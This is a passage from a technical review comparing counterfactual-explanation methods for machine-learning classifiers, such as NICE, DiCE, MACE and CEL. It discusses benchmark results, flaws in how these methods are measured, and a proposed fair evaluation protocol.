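| Method | Valid answers (%) | Rank for features changed | Rank for distance | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
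| NICE, sparsity version | 100 / 100 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 0.015 / 0.57 |
| Nearest training case | 100 / 100 | 5.3 / 4.9 | 5.3 / 4.9 | 0.006 / 0.10 |
| SEDC | 78 / 72 | 3.2 / 3.3 | 4.1 / 4.2 | 0.046 / 1.5 |
| DiCE | 70 / 63 | 3.7 / 4.1 | 4.9 / 5.5 | 131 / 2,017 |
| CFproto | 77 / 68 | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 19 / 799 |
| GeCo | 49 / 39 | 7.4 / 7.7 | 8.0 / 7.9 | 1.6 / 6.5 |

SEDC works like NICE but copies each feature's average or most common value instead of a neighbour's. CFproto normally uses gradients and steers the search towards typical training cases.

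NICE did best on every measure except speed, where only looking up the nearest training case was faster. But the study did not hold the objective and budget fixed across methods. A failed search received the worst rank, so the ranks for distance and features changed also reflect validity. DiCE and CFproto had to estimate gradients from queries to keep access equal, which helps explain why they were slow. DiCE averaged 34 minutes per explanation on forests, where the output is flat almost everywhere. None of the ten methods used the structure of the model, so the results don't measure how close NICE comes to a tailored method.

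GeCo's poor result conflicts with Schleich and Zhang's finding that it always succeeded. Brughmans and colleagues' text gives validity rates of 32% on networks and 36% on forests, even lower than those in their tables. The two studies used different datasets and models, but a drop from 100% to less than half suggests that the software or its settings may also have contributed.

Training data can help a search whatever the type of model. A training case with the requested label is already a valid input, so the search doesn't have to find one, which is the step that makes near-optimal search hard in theory. Tailored methods can use training data too, as LIRE does. If only one of the two methods in a comparison has the data, the comparison partly measures the value of the data. A bank usually has both the model and the data, while an outside auditor may have neither.

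A counterfactual can be taken directly from the training data by choosing the nearest case with the requested label. The next table uses Karimi and colleagues' results to show how much closer MACE's counterfactuals were, on average, than these cases, using L1 distance and the tighter tolerance.

| Data | Decision tree | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
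| Census income | 81% | 82% | 93% | 93% |
| Credit card defaults | 96% | 97% | 82% | 96% |

On COMPAS, looking up a training case was nearly as good as exact search. The data cover 5,278 people with five features, four of them categorical or ordinal, so most realistic combinations probably already occur in the data. DiCE also matched the optimal distance on a version of COMPAS whenever it found an answer. A method's success on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that it would do well elsewhere.

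Restricting which features may change can increase the distance to the nearest training case more than the distance to MACE's counterfactual. For a random forest on the census data, the nearest training case with the requested label differed in age from the original person in 92% of cases, compared with 20% for MACE's counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues then repeated the search for the affected people with age held fixed. MACE's distances doubled on average, while those of the nearest training case rose about three and a half times. Few people in the training data have both the same age and the requested label, but MACE can construct an input that meets both conditions.

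Returning a training case may also reveal a real customer's record. Copying only some of the record's values reveals less, but Schleich and Zhang still list privacy as an open problem for methods that take values from a database.

### Exact search on neural networks

Exact search was much slower on neural networks than on trees. Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. With L1 distance and the tighter tolerance, it averaged four minutes per explanation on COMPAS, 79 minutes on the credit card data and more than 12 hours on the census data. Looking up the nearest training case took less than seven seconds on all three datasets.

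In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) note that the logic solver might never finish, even on a network with about 20 neurons. They use integer programming instead, searching first within a very small distance of the original input. If they find no counterfactual there, they increase the distance limit exponentially until they do. They then use binary search to narrow down the shortest distance to a counterfactual.

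Starting with a small search region around the original input helps because it limits the values that each neuron can take. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2a − 3b, both features range from 0 to 1, and the original input is (0.5, 0.5). Over the full range, the neuron's input lies between −3 and 2, so the solver needs a yes-or-no variable to represent whether the neuron is active. If neither feature may move by more than 0.05, the input lies between −0.75 and −0.25, so the neuron is always inactive and the solver can drop the variable. For deeper layers, Mohammadi and colleagues solve two small optimisation problems per neuron to find its lowest and highest possible input.

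They report that their method always found a counterfactual and was faster than gradient-based search on networks of the size used for loan and bail decisions. If that holds more widely, gradient search has no speed advantage on such networks. But the two methods had different objectives, because DiCE, the gradient method they compare against, minimises a weighted sum that includes validity, while the integer program makes validity a constraint. Larger networks are still a problem. Sadiku and colleagues note in their more recent paper that Tsiourvas and colleagues had to restrict their integer program's search because it scaled poorly to complex networks.

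Newer work uses exact search to find counterfactuals that meet requirements beyond validity. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, add a confidence requirement to the integer program for the closest counterfactual. They set aside some labelled cases and measure how strongly the model favours the wrong class in each. They use these measurements to set a threshold that determines which classes remain plausible for any new input. The requested class must be the only plausible one for the counterfactual.

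The stricter program can never return a closer counterfactual than the original program does, so any extra distance comes from requiring greater confidence. In its simplest form, the confidence requirement depends only on the model's class scores and the threshold. A black-box solver that receives probabilities could therefore check it with one query per candidate, although it could not prove that its answer was the closest.

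None of these studies runs a genetic search and an exact solver on the same neural network. Schleich and Zhang came closest by testing GeCo, a genetic search, on a network with 20 hidden units, but MACE, the exact solver, did not support that network. They instead compared GeCo with a version of DiCE that trains another neural network to generate counterfactuals. On the census data, GeCo changed 1.8 features on average and DiCE changed 5.4. DiCE was 15.5 times faster, but its counterfactuals were 4.4 times as far from the original input. DiCE needed gradients and GeCo did not, so greater access to the model did not produce better explanations here. However, the two methods had different objectives, and this version of DiCE generates each counterfactual in a single pass, so it cannot refine the result for the individual input.

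### What gradients and sparsity terms add

S-CFE, a gradient method by Sadiku and colleagues, allows a more direct test of the sparsity term because two versions of its objective differ only in that term. One limits the number of changed features, and the other uses the more common L1 penalty. The table shows results for neural networks, with the number of changed features followed by the L2 distance.

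| Data (features) | Fixed limit: changed, L2 | L1 penalty: changed, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| House prices (12) | 2, 2.59 | 6.3, 2.52 |
| Wine (13) | 2, 3.31 | 6.7, 2.83 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | 25, 6.74 | 115, 8.07 |

Sadiku and colleagues chose the limits of 2 and 25 in advance, so the low counts follow from the setup. The limits had little effect on validity, which stayed at 100% on the two smaller datasets and was 99.1% on the digits, compared with 99.3% for the L1 penalty. The L2 distance rose by 3% on the house data and 17% on the wine data, but fell by 16% on the digits. L1 penalties are popular partly because they are convex, but here a non-convex limit gave much shorter explanations with little or no extra distance.

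Knowing the form of the model still helped with proximity. On linear classifiers with eight features, Sadiku and colleagues compared S-CFE with Artelt and Hammer's convex programs, which minimise L1 distance and require the counterfactual to resemble the training data. S-CFE changed exactly one feature, while the programs changed an average of 1.13 on the house data and 1.37 on the wine data. But S-CFE's L2 distances were 50% to 90% greater. The limit of one feature explains only part of this, because S-CFE's distances were still 33% to 73% greater when it used an L1 penalty instead. The methods also handled plausibility differently, so these results do not isolate the solver's effect.

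The benefit of gradients over queries should depend mainly on the number of features. A user who receives only scores can estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, which takes 13 queries for 12 features and 785 for an image of 784 pixels. Over the 200 steps that S-CFE takes, this requires 2,600 queries for 12 features and 157,000 for the image. With 12 features, the user could therefore imitate S-CFE with far fewer queries than one run of CoGS uses. Estimating gradients this way requires a model whose score changes smoothly, which rules out tree ensembles.

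## Broad benchmarks and the effect of measurement choices

Most of the comparisons so far tested a few methods on one or two kinds of model. Broad benchmarks run many methods on many datasets, so their results should apply more widely. In three such benchmarks, no method was best on every measure, but none of the three shows how much using the model's structure improves a search.

### CEL and its one close test

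Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets for CEL, published in July 2026. Thirteen datasets were for classification and five for regression, where the model predicts a number. The classifiers were logistic regression and small neural networks. Ten methods explain one input at a time, and the other four search for changes that work for a group of inputs or a whole dataset.

No method was best in every comparison. Among the single-input methods for classification, CADEX, which uses gradients, found the closest counterfactuals, and DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which favour counterfactuals that resemble the training data, produced valid ones nearly every time. CCHVAE took 12 seconds on average, and CEGP, the slowest method, took 474 seconds.

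DiCE's low count may not be a result of black-box search. DiCE can search by random sampling, a genetic algorithm, a lookup among training cases or gradient descent. The CEL paper doesn't name the mode it used, but the library's documentation page, *DICE*, shows that its code selects gradient descent. By default, the same code moves continuous features back towards their original values after the search, which may be why DiCE changed so few features. It also drops inputs for which DiCE found no counterfactual, and one of its two functions explains only the first five inputs it receives. The documentation is undated, so the published results may come from a different version.

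The earlier studies of DiCE also used different modes, so a result for DiCE is weak evidence about black-box solvers unless the study names the mode.

CEL's only close test of query-only search against gradient search is on regression. It compares Spooner and colleagues' Bayesian optimisation method with Wachter and colleagues' gradient-based method. Each had to raise the model's prediction by 20% of the target variable's range. Both missed the requested value by about 0.1 on average, but Bayesian optimisation took 69.5 seconds and Wachter's method took 7.4. Furman and colleagues call Wachter's method the clear choice for regression.

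Both methods' errors are large relative to the requested change. The target variable runs from 0 to 1, so the requested rise is 0.2, and each method only halved the error that would result from changing nothing. Some of the targets may have been unreachable, as some were in Spooner and colleagues' own tests. The main regression results also leave out distance, so they don't show which method changed the input less.

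The difference in time depends on how fast the model is. A small network returns a prediction almost instantly, so most of the 69.5 seconds probably went into refitting the Gaussian process. If Bayesian optimisation needed 100 queries, the gradient method needed 1,000 steps, and each query or step took a second, Bayesian optimisation would finish in about three minutes, including refitting, and the gradient method in about 17. CEL measures seconds, not queries, so its results don't show which method would suit a slow or expensive model.

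CEL also averages its classification results over logistic regression and neural networks. This hides the difference between model types that matters most here, because a convex program can use the form of a linear model but not that of a network. Artelt and Hammer's convex method, which the benchmark includes, varied more in validity than any other method. It may have done well on the linear models and badly on the networks, but the averages don't separate the two.

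### Two earlier benchmarks

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, ran ten methods on 22 datasets and 3,925 inputs. All the models were neural networks with one hidden layer, and every method used its default settings. The study found no overall winner, as did CEL five years later.

Growing spheres, a query-only method, found the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs, with a mean L2 distance of 0.75. The mean was 4.3 for CADEX, which found counterfactuals for the most inputs (90%). But the networks received each categorical feature as a set of yes-or-no columns, and growing spheres treats those columns as ordinary numbers, so it can return impossible inputs, such as a person who is 40% married. When Mazzine and Martens excluded impossible inputs, growing spheres had 77% fewer counterfactuals.

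Mazzine and Martens also ran two versions of the same method, ALIBIC, one that took gradients from the network's weights and one that estimated them from queries. On numerical data, the mean L2 distances of the realistic counterfactuals were 1.26 with true gradients and 1.27 with estimated ones. Growing spheres averaged 1.14, and the rankings of all three were statistically tied. This is good evidence that a search can work well without direct access to gradients on small networks with numerical features, although the two ALIBIC versions may not have succeeded on the same inputs. The version that estimated gradients also tended to slow down as the number of features grew.

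The benchmark also included MACE, the logic-based exact method, but it was never among the best-ranked for L2 distance. An exact method can rank low only if it fails, stops early or minimises a different distance. The ranks don't separate these causes, so they don't show how close the other methods came to the optimum.

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) ran four methods on decision trees, random forests and neural networks, using five datasets, and concluded that the kind of model had no significant impact. The table gives their results on breast cancer data with 30 features. Each cell shows the mean L1 distance, then the mean number of features changed.

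| Method | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres | 0.13, 1.7 | 0.73, 7.4 | 1.04, 12.1 |
| DiCE | 0.94, 2.4 | 3.13, 7.4 | 1.35, 2.5 |
| Prototype | 9.83, 29.6 | 9.83, 29.6 | 9.83, 29.6 |
| Wachter's method | 24.84, 30.0 | 24.84, 30.0 | 24.84, 30.0 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion. Growing spheres moved the input eight times as far on the network as on the tree and changed seven times as many features. Its results on diabetes data follow the same pattern. Prototype and Wachter's method each have identical figures across all three models, which would be very unlikely if their answers depended on the model. Either both searches ended at the same points whatever the model, or there was an error in the experiment.

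Even the differences for growing spheres are hard to interpret. The method's counterfactuals may be farther away on the network because the search did worse there, or because the closest counterfactual is farther away. Only a comparison with the optimum could distinguish these explanations. The benchmark also couldn't measure how much using the trees' structure helps, because none of the four methods used it.

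### Different goals

The methods in these benchmarks differ in their objectives as well as in how they search. Wachter's method optimises for closeness to the original input, PPCEF for realistic counterfactuals, and DiCE's gradient mode for a varied set of them. A method that uses more knowledge of the model may return a more distant counterfactual simply because it has to meet more requirements.

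In one of Moreira and colleagues' diabetes cases, growing spheres changed the prediction by making the patient five years older. DiCE was not allowed to change her age or number of pregnancies, so it lowered her skin thickness from 33 to 9.9. Growing spheres found the closer counterfactual, but the two methods were solving different problems because only DiCE had to keep age fixed.

A method's goal can have a large effect on the distance it achieves. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tests whether counterfactuals stay valid after the model changes, for example through retraining. Two of its methods work alike and are equally robust, but one applies a stricter threshold. On home-equity loan data, the stricter threshold raised the mean distance from 0.959 to 1.367, an increase of 43%. In a benchmark that reported only distance, that increase would look like the result of a poor solver.

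### Averaging over successes

As with the missing answers in the LVQ study, averaging distance only over successes can favour a method that fails on hard inputs, so the ranking depends on how a study treats failures. Suppose method A solves nine easy inputs at a distance of 1 and a hard one at a distance of 11, while method B solves only the easy ones, at a distance of 1.2. A's average is 2 and B's is 1.2, so B ranks first even though A does better on every input.

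| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over each method's own successes | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean over inputs that both solved | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Median, counting a failure as infinitely far | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean rank, counting a failure as last | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean, using a training case 14 away after a failure | 2.0 | 2.48 |

Each alternative has a drawback. The mean over common inputs leaves out the hard case, which may matter most. Ranks don't reflect the size of the difference, so B would rank just as low if its distances were 1.001. The fallback is the most practical option because it measures what a user would receive, but it requires training data.

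On datasets that mix numbers and categories, Mazzine and Martens report a mean L2 distance of 11.25 for CADEX's realistic counterfactuals and 2.19 for SEDC's. But CADEX found realistic counterfactuals for 597 of the 1,000 inputs, and SEDC for only 114. SEDC's mean may be lower because it is the better method where it works, or because it solved only the easy cases.

Other measures have the same weakness. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, 93.1% of the valid counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME remained valid on wine data after the model changed. But only 72.8% of its answers were valid to begin with, so 67.8% of all requests ended in a robust counterfactual, a lower share than simply returning a nearby training case achieved.

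### When a feature counts as changed

Mazzine and Martens count a feature as unchanged only if its value is exactly equal to the original. Converting a value to another scale and back can therefore register as a change because of rounding error. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004.

A tolerance removes these spurious changes, but its value affects the ranking. Suppose one method moves three features by 0.5 each, and another moves two features by 0.5 and six by 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first method changes fewer features (three against eight), but with a tolerance of 0.05, the second does (two against three).

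Some sparsity objectives don't count how many numerical features change. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, train a generator with a "sparsity loss" that adds the L1 distance over numerical features to the number of categorical features changed. Moving 12 numerical features by 0.01 each adds 0.12 to this loss, while changing one category adds 1. A method can therefore achieve a low loss while changing every numerical feature.

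Reporting a share instead of a count also makes mistakes more likely. Mazzine and Martens report that SEDC left 93% of features unchanged on average and SYNAS, a gradient-based method, 87%. They then swap the two methods when they write that SYNAS changes 7% and SEDC 13%.

### Feature scaling

One extreme value in the data can change which of two counterfactuals is closer. Suppose an applicant could get a loan by earning £6,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. Incomes in the data run from zero to £200,000 and debts from zero to £40,000. CEL divides each change in a numerical feature by the feature's range, which gives a distance of 0.03 for the income change and 0.10 for the debt change. If the only customer earning £200,000 were removed and the next highest income were £50,000, the distance for the income change would rise to 0.12, and the debt change would be closer.

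Dividing by the median absolute deviation avoids this sensitivity to one extreme value, but the deviation can be zero. This happens for capital gains if more than half of the customers have none, and any change to that feature then makes the distance infinite unless the software replaces the zero with another number. Very small deviations may explain why some of Mazzine and Martens' mean distances on this measure are in the hundreds of thousands.

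The choice of distance measure changed which method ranked first in the study, even though the counterfactuals were the same. On the mixed datasets, growing spheres did best under L2 distance, but SEDC did best under a distance based on median absolute deviations.

Their formula for standardising features also divides by the variance instead of the usual standard deviation. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the result depends on the units. With a standard deviation of £10,000, a £10,000 rise in income counts as 0.0001 when the data are in pounds and 0.1 when they are in thousands of pounds. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 1 in both cases.

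Categorical features raise a similar problem. If marital status is encoded as one yes-or-no column per category, changing it from single to married flips two columns and adds 2 to the L1 distance, whereas moving a numeric feature scaled from 0 to 1 across its whole range adds only 1. A study that measures distance on these columns therefore penalises methods that change categories.

### Unequal budgets and untuned baselines

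The ranking of two solvers can also depend on when the search stops. Suppose solver C reaches a distance of 3.0 after 1,000 queries and 2.2 after 100,000, while solver D reaches 2.5 and 2.4. An auditor who pays for each query would do better with D than C, unlike a bank that runs its own model. A study that gives C 1,000 queries and D 100,000 would report 3.0 against 2.4 and miss C's advantage at 100,000 queries.

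Benchmarks need to report both running time and the number of queries, because running time also depends on the programming language, the hardware and the library's overhead. They also need to report preparation separately. Samoilescu and colleagues' generator produces a counterfactual in one pass, but only after training on many queries. If training took a million queries, that would average 1,000 per explanation for a bank with 1,000 applicants and one per explanation for a bank with a million.

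Results for Wachter's method show how much a baseline's settings can matter. Moreira and colleagues found that it produced by far the most distant counterfactuals in their benchmark, and they advise against using it. In CEL, its counterfactuals are among the closest. The studies used different data and software, but a method built to minimise distance shouldn't come last on distance unless its search is failing.

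*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that Wachter's method produced valid counterfactuals in 84.6% of cases, while every other method reached 100%, and attributes the failures to gradient search getting stuck in local minima. Restarting the search from a few new points, or giving validity a higher weight, might have prevented many of these failures. Mazzine and Martens acknowledge that default settings may explain some of the poor results in their own study.

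Small samples add to the uncertainty. Moreira and colleagues explained 20 inputs per model and ran each method five times on each input. The repeated runs show how much the search varies, but the 100 runs still cover only 20 inputs. For a method that succeeds on 90% of inputs, the standard error of the success rate with 20 inputs is about 7 percentage points.

### Tests run by the inventors

In most of the comparisons in the earlier sections, the inventors of one of the methods ran the tests. Stefanowski (2026) notes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that papers introducing a method generally show it outperforming earlier ones on selected measures.

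This can happen without bad faith, because inventors know which settings suit their own method and tend to measure what they designed it to achieve. They are less likely to do either for rival methods, which may partly explain why GeCo did so much worse in the study by NICE's inventors than in its own inventors' tests.

CEL is a milder case. Two of its authors, Furman and Zięba, helped invent PPCEF, as did Stefanowski. PPCEF looks for inputs that have a high probability under a density model, which is a statistical model of the training data. In the example code on CEL's package page, Furman and colleagues use the same density model to guide PPCEF and to score how realistic its counterfactuals are. If the benchmark did this too, PPCEF had an advantage on that measure. It had no such advantage on distance, where CADEX did better.

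Claims of proven optimality are less open to this concern, because anyone who finds a closer counterfactual refutes them. Developers of heuristics can publish every counterfactual along with the model, so that others can recompute the distances, counts and labels without rerunning the search.

### A fair protocol

To measure the value of structure, a study should change what the solver knows about the model and keep everything else the same. The ALIBIC pair came close to this for gradients. A fuller test would follow these steps:

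1. Fix one objective for all methods, including the distance, the scaling and the treatment of categories. Give every method the same constraints and the same access to training data.
2. Choose the inputs in advance, and use at least a few hundred. Tune every method on a separate set, with the same number of trial settings for each.
3. Set several budgets, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, and report the distance at each. Record seconds and preparation time separately. A gradient usually costs a few times as much as a query, so count it accordingly.
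4. Run the same reset-and-repair pass on every method's answers, charge its queries to the budget, and check validity again afterwards.
5. Report the share of failures, the distances on inputs that all methods solved, and the results with a fallback for failures. Compare the methods input by input, because an average can hide a method that is slightly better on most inputs and much worse on a few.
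6. Give the number of changed features at two tolerances, next to the distance.
7. Compute the exact optimum wherever a solver can find it, and report each method's distance as a ratio to it.

The exact reference is often cheap. For a linear classifier that accepts when w·x + b ≥ 0, the shortest distances from a refused input x to the boundary are

L1: |w·x + b| / maxⱼ |wⱼ|

L2: |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

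For the rule 2a + b ≥ 4 and the input (0, 0), the formulas give 4/2 = 2 and 4/√5 ≈ 1.79, the same as in the first worked example. If the features have upper and lower limits, a small linear or quadratic program replaces the formulas. CEL could therefore add an exact reference for its logistic regression models on purely numerical data with very little computation.

For tree ensembles, the solvers by Khouna and colleagues can provide a reference for judging black-box answers. When an exact search runs out of time, its lower bound still gives a maximum for how far a black-box answer can be from the optimum.
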